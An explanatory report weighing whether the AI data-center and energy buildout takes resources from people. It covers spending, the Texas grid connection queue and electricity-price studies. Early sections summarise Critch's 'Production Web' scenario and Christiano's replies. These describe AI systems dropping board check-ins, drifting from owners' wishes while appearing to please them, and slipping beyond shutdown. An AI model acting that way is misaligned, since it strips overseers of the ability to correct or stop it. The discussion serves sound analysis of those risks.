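# How to judge whether the AI data-center and energy buildout diverts resources from human needs

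## The production web story and the buildout it is compared with

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centers, large buildings full of computers. Since 2024 a few very large technology companies, most of them American, have been rapidly building data centers for AI, along with the chips, power plants and grid connections they need. This buildout has started arguments about electricity bills, water, land and public money.

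A larger worry behind those arguments is that automated industry might one day take the resources people live on. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote about that worry in a March 2021 story, "The Production Web". Some people now see the buildout as the start of the process he described, while others see it as ordinary investment by companies that answer to paying customers, shareholders and regulators.

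### Critch's story

Critch (2021) wrote *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* for researchers who study how AI could end humanity. It tells a story about a catastrophe that no single person, company or machine causes. The story begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flows, work processes and messages, then recommends more profitable decisions. Competing technology companies develop versions of it as a "management assistant". Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them, and it spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers at various levels and sometimes the chief executive. Companies that hold back fall behind, so every company comes under pressure to automate.

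The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest, and a small economy develops among them. They work in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, with robots that can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together they form the production web, a network of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from outside. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

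For a while people benefit, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts do little, because competition law depends on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods. Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing goals at odds with human survival. By then nobody can shut the facilities down, because they are everywhere, they are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep people content, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Finally, resources that people need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and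 the oxygen in the air, run down until people can no longer survive.

Critch told the story three times, changing the details but not the ending. In one variant, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too. Governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract them and boom as a result, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. He thinks competitive pressure to produce drives every version, whoever carries out each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. People disagree about whether competition would take an economy as far as Critch's ending.

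The story has no data centers. It mentions electricity only as something the robot manufacturers need, and utilities only as one of the industries that automate. That alone doesn't invalidate the comparison, since Critch meant the details to be interchangeable. The order of events is a stronger objection, because in all three versions people lose control of the companies before the land, water and air run down. The story therefore gives no reason to expect depletion while people can still stop the companies responsible, though a data center that draws on a town's water supply in 2026 may remind a reader of the story's last paragraph.

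The resources also differ. The machines in Critch's story use up resources that people need but the machines don't, whereas much of the present dispute is about electricity, which both need. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) argues that AI could become so valuable that its owners bid the price of energy beyond what ordinary people can pay. Both dangers are forms of resource capture, in which automated production takes over inputs that people need, either because nobody can stop it (Critch) or because it can pay more (Smith).

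### What a data center does

A data center houses racks of computers called servers, along with the equipment that connects, powers and cools them. Long before the AI boom, companies and governments used data centers to store files, host websites and run business software, mostly on general-purpose chips. AI relies mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Servers full of GPUs need a lot of power in a small space. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reported in April 2026 in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

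AI companies use these machines for training and inference. Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits a very large body of examples. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, so the computing it needs depends on how many people use the model and what they ask for. The IEA calculates that if AI answered every conventional internet search in the world with a simple text reply, it would use less than 1% of the electricity data centers use today. Making video, or having a model reason at length or carry out a long task on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times more electricity than a simple text reply. Electricity use has therefore kept rising even though the energy for any given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year.

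Hyperscalers are companies that own very large fleets of data centers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta. Their spending on construction and equipment is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets rather than on wages or electricity bills. The lifespans of these assets vary widely. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its latest spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

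News reports give the size of data centers in either gigawatts (GW) or terawatt-hours (TWh), which are easy to confuse. Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which a site can draw electricity, while terawatt-hours measure energy, the amount it uses over a period. One GW is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household electricity bills. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.

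*AI First* (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026) puts a conventional data center at 5 to 10 MW and a hyperscale one for AI at 100 MW or more, or as much electricity over a year as about 80,000 American households use. The research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating site in September 2026, at about 946 MW. At full power all year, it would use 8.3 TWh. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is planned to reach 5 GW.

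### How large the buildout is

The capital expenditure of the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA, and just five of them now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. For 2026 the four main hyperscalers plan to spend $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of the companies' own figures. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, as Chang (2026) notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. The companies raised their plans steeply between January and July. In October Meta raised the low end of its range, while Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

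| Planned capital expenditure for 2026, in billions of dollars | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Actual spending has kept pace with the plans. Fitzgerald estimates that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Financial Times, as reported by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, put the figure at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from Amazon, for which Fitzgerald also counts finance leases, long-term rental contracts that work much like purchases.

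These totals overstate spending on AI in some respects. Amazon also runs a retail and delivery business, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion total in the third quarter, or about 65%. Cloud data centers also do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

The totals also omit some data center spending. Meta is putting up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and will rent the finished buildings, so most of that construction never appears in its capital expenditure. The totals also exclude other companies that are building, such as SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers in Tennessee and planned to invest $88.1 billion across the whole company in 2026. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports a broader IEA figure of $565 billion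 for worldwide investment in data centers of every kind in 2025.

The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and expects their use to roughly double by 2030. World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so data centers used about 1.7% of it. Power plants generated 32,402 TWh, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), and data centers used 1.5% of that. Generation exceeds consumption because power plants use some electricity themselves and the grid loses some on the way to customers.

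The 485 TWh, too, covers far more than AI, since email, video streaming, online shops and bank records all run in data centers. The IEA's growth figures imply a ceiling on AI's share, though only a rough one because some AI also runs in ordinary data centers. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, while data centers as a whole added about 70 TWh. Unless other data centers cut their consumption, the AI-focused sites added at most 70 TWh, so they used at most about 210 TWh in 2025, or some 43% of the total.

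Capacity figures in gigawatts can make data centers' electricity use look larger than it is. The IEA put the capacity of the world's data centers at about 120 GW, as TechRadar reports in *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. At full power all year, that much capacity would use about 1,050 TWh, more than double what data centers consumed in 2025. Part of the gap exists because the capacity figure is more recent. The IEA also points out that operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. The figures for the 93 purpose-built AI sites that the agency follows by satellite also describe the power the sites could draw, not what they use. That capacity grew from under 2 GW to about 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and would reach about 50 GW if the owners finish the sites.

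Data centers use less than 2% of the world's electricity, but their share is higher in the places where they cluster. Smith puts the US share at over 7%, while Yau and colleagues put it at 4 to 5% and note that no official figure exists yet. The concentration is even greater within countries. Asianet Newsable reports from the IEA's outlook that planned data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed the peak demand that the grids can now support, though the agency does not expect companies to build them all.

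### Two readings of the buildout

Yau and colleagues argue that the buildout diverts resources, meaning that people get less of a resource, or pay more for it, than they would have without the construction. They wrote for the Climate and Community Institute and the Revolving Door Project, two American groups that want to slow the buildout. They say subsidies, low corporate taxes and weakened environmental rules steer money and electricity to data centers, when a different government could steer them to clean power, housing and public transit. Because they blame political decisions, which other decisions could reverse, their case does not depend on machines escaping human control as the companies in Critch's story do.

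Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, represents the view that the buildout is ordinary investment. He told investors in October that customers who buy AI also buy more of Amazon's other computing services, and that the company can pay for its plans. Smith partly agrees. He regards the buildout as the main source of current American growth and warns that a general ban would eliminate jobs and reduce retirement savings. He would still welcome long-run limits on the resources that go to AI, because AI could outbid people for energy.

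## Stating the claim so that evidence could refute it

The claim that the buildout diverts resources from human needs can mean that a data center has raised its neighbors' electricity bills, or that industry has begun to escape human control, as in Critch's story. The two meanings need different evidence, but people who argue about data centers often shift between them. Four tests distinguish them: rivalry, displacement, purpose and control.

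### The four tests

A resource meets the rivalry test if giving data centers more of it leaves less for everyone else. Electricity meets the test on a hot evening when every power plant in a region is already running, but not at three in the morning, when idle plants can supply a data center without depriving anyone. The result can also change over the years, because strong demand gives producers a reason to add supply.

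The displacement test is whether the buildout has diverted resources, leaving people with less or making them pay more. It depends on a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the buildout. Suppose a household pays $160 a month for electricity and would have paid $150 if nobody had built data centers nearby. The displacement is $10 a month, even if the household paid $170 the year before. Researchers have to estimate the $150, and careful estimates can differ. Without a counterfactual, evidence can't refute the claim, because any rise in price will seem to confirm it.

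Any large industry meets these two tests somewhere. A new hospital hires electricians whom house builders wanted and nurses who worked at nearby clinics, and its staff push up local rents, so some residents pay more. Hardly anyone would say the hospital diverts resources from human needs, because it serves them. Data centers have human customers too, so displacement by itself shows only that some people gain at the expense of others. That can be unfair and expensive, and governments have long dealt with it through taxes, charges and planning rules.

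The purpose test is whether the output still serves people. Sales to other companies prove little, since steelmakers also sell to companies and their steel ends up in cars and bridges. The test therefore depends on where the chain of sales ends. The production web claim would gain support if automated companies bought a growing share of one another's output and less of it reached people. Paying human customers at the end of the chain would be evidence against the claim.

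The control test is whether people can still stop or redirect the activity. The claim loses support each time a government, court or board halts a project its owners wanted to continue, as Texas did temporarily in 2026. It gains support if such attempts keep failing, or if nobody dares to try because too much depends on the machines.

The production web differs from ordinary investment only in purpose and control. Rivalry and displacement could still do great harm on their own if AI outbid people for energy, as Smith fears. But evidence about electricity bills cannot show that companies have stopped serving people or that people can no longer stop them.

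### Christiano's objection and Critch's reply

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people want), questioned the story in its comments. He agreed that competition would push companies to automate, produce and reinvest. But he argued that a company whose machines served the interests of its shareholders would do the same, and the shareholders would own the proceeds. So he asked Critch to name the point at which such a company uses its resources against its shareholders' interests.

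Christiano asked the same about the story's ending, in which the machines still get their factories and electricity while food and oxygen run short. He argued that machines that served people would put as much effort into securing food and oxygen as into anything else. An automated chief executive that saw the danger coming would also explain it to its board, since it would want people's help to avoid it. Christiano concluded that the machines in the story don't do what their owners want. That would be an ordinary failure of alignment, and competition would not be the main cause.

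Christiano also doubted that companies with no human aims would pull ahead quickly. Suppose that people reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on things people want. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller in the simplest model, where the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share reinvested. The owner's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so the owner's share of the economy falls by 31%. Christiano added that taxes typically move far more than that from heavy savers to everyone else.

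Critch replied that the failure happens among the boards. At first, each board meets regularly with its automated chief executive and corrects its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival companies are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. He argued that under this pressure, companies that seek only to acquire more resources tend to beat companies that also care about something else.

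He treats alignment as a matter of degree, and he used arithmetic to show why a small shortfall worries him. 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison fits a company only if its small departures from what people want compound and nobody corrects them along the way. The check-ins were meant to catch and correct them.

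Christiano was not persuaded. In his view, a system that keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. He also asked why the companies in the web would cooperate with one another better than countries do. An American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose ground to one that sold it. Critch thought that the parts of each company that bargain fastest would strike deals with one another and gradually take over their companies, but he gave no example that satisfied Christiano.

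Another commenter argued that a handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown, and that loyal AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance that, within this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

Much of the disagreement depends on how much it costs to keep people in charge. If check-ins cost a company little, companies that keep them can survive, and Christiano is right that the pressure is too weak to matter. If they cost a lot, Critch's boards face a real dilemma. Critch's reply explains how people could lose control of initially loyal machines, but it explains the final shortage less well. A company that still worked for its owners would have good reason to sell them drinking water. The shortage would therefore require machines that no longer serve anyone,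 or people who have nothing left to pay with.

### What each side predicts about the buildout

Neither man was writing about data centers, but their arguments lead to different expectations about them. But both men would expect companies to spend heavily on a profitable new technology, so the size of the hyperscalers' budgets doesn't favor either side.

If Critch is right, we should see boards and managers hand more decisions to software and check them less often, even when boards say they would rather not. Attempts to agree on restraint should fail even when most companies want it, and companies should make a larger share of their sales to one another. If Christiano is right, we should see owners get their money out when they ask for it. A rising share price would not settle this, since the price can rise while shareholders' needs go unmet. We should also see companies cut back when returns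 disappoint, and a shortage of something people need should attract investment in supplying it.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argues that removing one company would change little, because competitive pressure does not depend on who carries out each step. He describes the pressure as a control loop, somewhat like a thermostat. When a producer slows down, faster ones take its business, and the economy returns to its course. In one of his examples, an AI company that holds to its own safety standards falls behind the others. He concludes that reforming or closing a single company may not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure itself through arrangements that reward cooperation.

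For the buildout, this means that if one hyperscaler dropped out, its rivals would take over its sites, chips and power. That would not show that the process is harmful, because the same thing happens when a bakery closes and other bakeries serve its customers. Critch says that some processes of this kind are good, and he notes that companies have also raced toward higher standards.

Technology executives sometimes defend their budgets by saying they must spend or fall behind. Such statements are some evidence of competitive pressure but weak evidence for the rest of Critch's argument, because an executive would say the same if customers were waiting for computing or investors were uneasy about the bill. The evidence would be stronger if a company had sought limits together with its rivals, failed to get them, and then spent money its own board thought it should not spend, and weaker if companies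 that held back kept their customers. A board that approves a huge construction budget also has not given up its check-ins, the step that matters in Critch's account.

### Common errors in the evidence

Accurate figures about the buildout can still be of little use for any of the four tests. People commonly mistake announced spending for actual spending. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, reports that SpaceX appears to have received a permit for a $24 billion project in Texas. At that stage the $24 billion is only planned, and it is almost no help in estimating how many electricians or transformers the project has taken from anyone else. Announcements also overlap, since a developer, its tenant and its chip supplier may each announce the same building.

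The error usually shows in a total without dates. Company accounts and counts of finished buildings are better sources. At a large AI campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle counted six of eight buildings as delivered in September 2026, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW. Promised benefits need the same care. Oracle's representatives have said the Abilene project will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100.

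Abilene also shows how easily local effects can be mistaken for national ones. According to Kern, rents there are up nearly 50%. That is serious for tenants and may well be displacement, but it isn't evidence about rents in the rest of the country. An oil boom can do the same to a city of that size. Local benefits don't simply add up to national ones either. Abilene's sales tax revenue was running 34% ahead of the previous year through May, but some of that revenue may have come from workers who would otherwise have spent their money in another city. Global figures can also hide local effects, since a town's grid can be full even though data centers use a small share of the world's electricity.

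Before-and-after comparisons are even riskier when they have no control group, meaning similar places that did not get data centers. During one week in July 2026, wholesale electricity in northern Texas cost less than $30 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) at the hour of highest demand, according to S&P Global. At the August 2023 peak it had cost nearly $2,400. Texas kept adding data centers between those dates, but solar output at the peak hour also grew from nearly 10 GW to nearly 29 GW, and by July 2026 batteries had power to spare and natural gas was cheap. Crediting data centers with the 99% drop in price would ignore these other changes, and the price might have been even lower without the data centers. It would be the same mistake to blame them for every bill that has gone up since 2024.

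A control group helps to separate these causes. Suppose bills rose 20% over two years in counties with new data centers and 14% in similar counties without them. The data centers might then account for 6 percentage points of the increase. That estimate could be too low if the two groups of counties share a grid, because data centers may raise bills in both. It would also be too low if developers chose counties where bills were already rising more slowly.

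### A worked example: the Texas connection queue

A fourth error is to treat requests for a grid connection as demand for electricity. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the state's main grid. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state senators by its chief executive, puts requests from large users at about 474 GW in June, around 90% of it for data centers. That is 5.2 times the grid's record demand of 91.1 GW, set on July 22 (US Energy Information Administration, *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record*, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott made this comparison in a letter in August and warned that "unprecedented load growth" could endanger the grid (POWER Magazine, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

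The division is correct, but the two numbers measure different things. The 91.1 GW is the electricity customers drew in one hour. The 474 GW is what applicants say they want to be able to draw at some point up to 2033, and for years applying cost them little. Latitude Media reports that industry experts suspect large users of filing many requests and waiting to see which succeed. A 2025 state law now makes applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, but a developer could still be requesting the same power in another state. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

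ERCOT's records show how quickly the number shrinks. In April, ERCOT (2026) reported that applicants for 321 GW, out of 446 GW at the time, had not submitted any of the technical studies it needs to begin a review. In September it sorted the projects for its first group study, which will work out how much power the grid can give each one. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT excluded 373 projects (302.2 GW) and conditionally admitted 204 (66.4 GW) to a top tier and 158 (127.9 GW) to a second tier. The three groups total about 497 GW, slightly more than the June count.

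Admission to the study doesn't mean that a project will go ahead. Applicants must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. They must also show that they are ready to build, for instance with a lease or property deed and permits, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that a state audit of these projects could hold up 49.8 GW of load. That is about a tenth of the requests.

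The sites furthest along in the process already use power. By July, ERCOT had approved 9,456 MW of large users to switch on (ERCOT, 2026). Their individual peaks that month added up to 4,370 MW. They did not all peak in the same hour, so they accounted for less than 5% of demand at the grid's record peak.

| Large users on the Texas grid, 2026 | Gigawatts | Compared with the record peak of 91.1 GW |
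|---|---|---|
| All connection requests (June) | 474 | 520% |
| Admitted to the first group study (September) | 194.3 | 213% |
| Top tier of that study (September) | 66.4 | 73% |
| Approved to switch on (July) | 9.5 | 10% |
| Sum of each site's highest use (July) | 4.4 | 5% |

The bottom row is the right one for judging whether data centers are taking electricity from Texans now, although it leaves out sites too small or too old to have gone through ERCOT's approval process for large users. The rows above it concern the future, and each is less certain than the one below. Even if companies built only the top tier, and it ran at full power, it would need nearly three-quarters as much electricity as the whole grid supplied in its busiest hour.

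Developers have asked to connect about 457 GW of generation and batteries to the same grid, through a separate queue for power plants. Anyone who takes the 474 GW of demand at face value should do the same with this supply, though solar panels and batteries cannot run around the clock. The demand queue also leaves out some real demand. Kern mentions a power plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection, and a site like that can compete for gas, turbines and workers without appearing in ERCOT's figures.

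Requests can also have effects themselves, because planners use them. Texas Tribune (2026) reports that ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April put peak demand in 2032 at 367,790 MW, with more than 250,000 MW of that from large projects. Vegas said that month that he expected less growth than the forecast showed. If utilities build power lines for data centers that never arrive, other customers may have to pay for the lines through higher bills.

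## Working out who pays for the electricity

Data centers pay for the electricity they use, but they also raise or lower what everyone else pays. The direction depends on how utilities add up their costs and how regulators divide them among customers. Nearly all the research on this question covers the United States.

### What a household bill pays for

A household's bill covers four main costs. Energy is the electricity itself, including the fuel that power plants burn. Capacity is the cost of having enough plants ready for the hours of highest demand. Transmission covers the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, and distribution covers the local poles and wires.

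In many states one utility owns all of this within its territory, and a state commission sets its rates. The commission multiplies the depreciated value of the utility's equipment by an approved rate of return, then adds running costs such as fuel, maintenance and taxes (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*). If the equipment is worth $5 billion and the approved return is 8%, customers pay investors $400 million a year on top of the running costs.

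In other states, utilities buy electricity from independent power plants in a wholesale market. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how that market sets a price. Each plant offers electricity at a price, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand. Every plant that runs receives the price offered by the last plant needed. Beer and her colleagues work for the consulting firm E3. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for their paper and reviewed it before publication.

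This pricing rule lets a data center raise other people's costs even though it pays for all its own electricity. Suppose customers use 20,000 MWh in an hour and the last plant charges $40 per MWh, for a total of $800,000. A data center adds 1,000 MWh, and the operator has to call on a plant that charges $44. All 21,000 MWh now cost $44 each, for a total of $924,000. The data center pays $44,000 of the $124,000 increase. The other customers pay the remaining $80,000, though they use no more electricity than before, and that money goes to plants that would have run anyway.

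Commissions then divide the costs among customer classes, usually households, businesses and industry. They typically allocate energy costs according to how much electricity each class uses, capacity costs according to how much each class draws when demand on the whole grid is highest, and many local costs according to each class's own peak demand. A data center runs fairly steadily and often connects directly to high-voltage lines, so it costs less to serve per kilowatt-hour than a house does. A lower rate for a data center is therefore not in itself a subsidy.

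### How a new large user changes the rate

A utility has fixed costs, such as power lines, that stay the same however much electricity people use. A large new customer spreads the existing fixed costs over more sales, but it may also force the utility to build more, which would add to them.

Suppose a utility has $1 billion in fixed costs a year, sells 10 TWh a year and pays $40 per MWh for energy. Its fixed costs come to $100 per MWh, so its average rate is $140 per MWh. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month pays $140. Then a data center arrives and uses 2 TWh a year, or about 228 MW around the clock.

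| | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Average rate per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000 million | 10 TWh | $140 |
| Nothing to build | $1,000 million | 12 TWh | $123 |
| $200 million a year of new fixed costs | $1,200 million | 12 TWh | $140 |
| $300 million a year of new fixed costs | $1,300 million | 12 TWh | $148 |

If the utility has spare capacity, the household's bill falls by about $17 a month. If the utility takes on $300 million a year of new fixed costs and every customer pays the same rate, the bill rises by about $8. The break-even point is $200 million a year, because that adds $100 for each of the 2 million new MWh, which is what existing customers already pay.

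In the last case, who pays depends on how the commission allocates costs. At a uniform rate, the data center contributes about $217 million toward fixed costs, which leaves other customers to cover $83 million of the new spending. If the commission charged the data center the full $300 million, other customers would still pay $140 per MWh. The commission could lower their bills by also charging the data center for part of the old equipment.

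A rise in the wholesale price makes it harder to break even. If the data center raises the price from $40 to $44 per MWh for everyone, the utility can take on only $152 million of new fixed costs a year before the average rate rises.

Timing also makes it harder to work out who pays. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which follows American counties from 2010 to 2024, finds that power capacity responds about three years after the first data center. Customers might therefore get the savings for a few years before the cost of new equipment reaches their bills. Utilities also risk building for data centers that never open, and the University of Florida points out that small municipal and cooperative utilities may have no full-time experts to help them avoid this.

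### Studies of retail rates

Retail electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, whose work Google's philanthropic arm supported. In 2025 the average residential price rose more than twice as fast as inflation. Storrow (2026) suggests in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* that 2025 may be when data centers began to outgrow some regional grids.

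Some of the steepest increases in electricity prices have little to do with data centers. Wildfire costs add roughly 4 cents per kWh in California, and the average household customer of Central Maine Power pays about $20 a month for recovery from the storms of early 2024. In Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, rates rose about as fast as the national average between 2019 and 2024. But a simple comparison of states can mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap.

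Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to remove that bias. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute. They needed a factor that affects where companies build data centers but doesn't itself affect electricity prices, and they chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Telecommunications companies laid fiber-optic cable, which data centers need, along those highways. The researchers used the highway plan to predict data center capacity from 2015 to 2024 and tested whether states with more predicted capacity had higher residential electricity rates, after allowing for population, economic output, region and year.

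Researchers report that each doubling of data center capacity cut residential rates by 3.5%, and that growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average customer's rates by about 6%. They attribute the lower rates to the spreading of fixed costs and to new power plants costing less than old ones.

Those percentages look somewhat too high. The study's equation relates the logarithm of what households pay to, in effect, the logarithm of data center capacity, with a coefficient of −0.035. Doubling capacity adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm, which implies that households pay about 2.4% less. A 3.5% fall would require capacity to grow about 2.7-fold. The 6% figure also uses the estimate for the whole decade. The study's estimate for 2019–2024 alone is half as large, which would put the fall nearer 3%.

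The method also has weaknesses. The highway plan predicts data center capacity only loosely, scoring 7.9 on the usual test of strength, where economists generally want at least 10. The authors therefore used a test that tolerates weak predictors, which gave a range from 1.4% to 12.1%. The plan also never changes, so the study has to compare different states instead of following each state over time. A state with long highways may have more room for cheap wind and solar power, or more wire to maintain per customer, and either could distort the result. Ordinary regression without the highways showed an effect close to zero. The authors also say that equipment shortages could reverse the effect, and their data stop before the price rises of 2025.

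Other researchers have found small increases. A working paper from MIT's Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research (CEEPR) estimates that data centers raised residential rates by 2.1% over 2010–2024. Beer and colleagues describe another working paper, from Georgia Tech, that found a small average increase in a subset of counties after the first data center opened. That result provides little evidence about places like northern Virginia, where hundreds of megawatts are clustered.

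Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, linked 385 data centers to the prices of 42 utilities that serve them. They used a statistical comparison to estimate what prices would have been without the data centers that opened between 2020 and 2025. They estimated that these data centers raised residential prices by $1.70 per MWh and industrial prices by $5.40 (Market Business News, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*).

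The $1.70 is about 4% of the rise in residential prices over the period, not a 4% rise in bills. The whole rise was about $42 per MWh, so other causes account for about $40 of it. The researchers found a clear price increase from colocation centers, whose owners rent space to other businesses, but not from data centers that belong to the largest technology companies. The work is preliminary, and 42 utilities cannot represent the whole country.

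### Wholesale prices and the 267% figure

Wholesale prices react faster than retail rates, which can take a year or more to pass through a commission. In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) used a model of individual power plants to estimate how data centers affect wholesale prices. For each hour, the model finds the cheapest set of plants that can meet demand. The researchers then subtract the data centers' demand, run the model again and compare the two prices.

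The October 2026 revision estimates that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025, and by 15.0% in northern Virginia. About half of the extra money generators received went to plants cheaper than the last one needed, as in the $80,000 example above. The first version, in March, estimated a national increase of 2 to 6%. It assumed that the flow of electricity between regions would have been the same without data centers, while the revision lets 23 regional markets trade with one another.

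The estimate depends on how much of their capacity data centers use, which their owners rarely disclose. About a third of the sites in the researchers' data don't publish their capacity at all. The comparison also assumes that the same power plants would exist without data centers. In that case, companies would probably have built fewer plants and closed more old ones, so the price would have been higher than the model suggests. The 6.9% therefore describes the short-run pressure on prices, before companies have had time to adjust supply.

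In the March version, Kay and colleagues found that data centers had added less than $1 per MWh to wholesale prices on the Texas grid, even though the state had the second-largest concentration of them. The increase was around $5 in the Carolinas and Virginia. They attribute the small increase in Texas to how quickly the state builds power plants.

Cornell University researchers found larger effects in particular places in a study published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that they estimated effects for 2025 of almost 20% in California's southern Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. The Dallas figure doesn't necessarily contradict the Dallas Fed's small effect for Texas. When power lines into a city are full, the city has to rely on expensive plants nearby, and its price can rise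 while prices in the rest of the state barely change.

People also cite a much larger figure, a 267% rise in wholesale prices near data centers. It most likely comes from a Bloomberg analysis of prices from the data company Grid Status. Newswav's *Electricity Bills Are Exploding, Are Data Centres the Hidden Cause?* cites that analysis for sharp increases since 2020. People usually quote 267% as the largest increase over five years, so it describes an extreme location rather than a typical one.

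It also doesn't show that data centers caused the rise, because it only compares before and after. Starting from 2020 makes the rise look larger, since the pandemic had cut demand and natural gas was cheap. Kay and colleagues compared northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers, with a scenario without data centers and estimated a 15% increase.

A 267% rise in the market price of energy would raise a household's bill by a much smaller percentage, because energy is only part of the retail rate. Suppose energy costs $20 per MWh out of a retail rate of $130. A 267% rise takes energy to about $73 and the retail rate to about $183, an increase of 41%. That would still be very painful, but it assumes that the household lives at the worst location and that its utility buys all its energy at the market price.

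### The PJM capacity auctions

The clearest evidence that data centers raise costs comes from PJM, the company that operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. New plants take years to build, so when expected demand rises faster than supply, the auction price can jump.

Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions* reports that auction prices rose by roughly 1,000% in two years. They reached a record $333.44 per megawatt-day in December 2025, then slipped to $325 in July 2026. A megawatt-day is one megawatt of capacity for one day. A household that draws 2 kW when the grid peaks needs 0.002 MW of capacity. At the record price, that costs about 67 cents a day, or $20 a month. A 1,000% increase implies that the price started at about an eleventh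 of the record, when the same capacity would have cost less than $2 a month.

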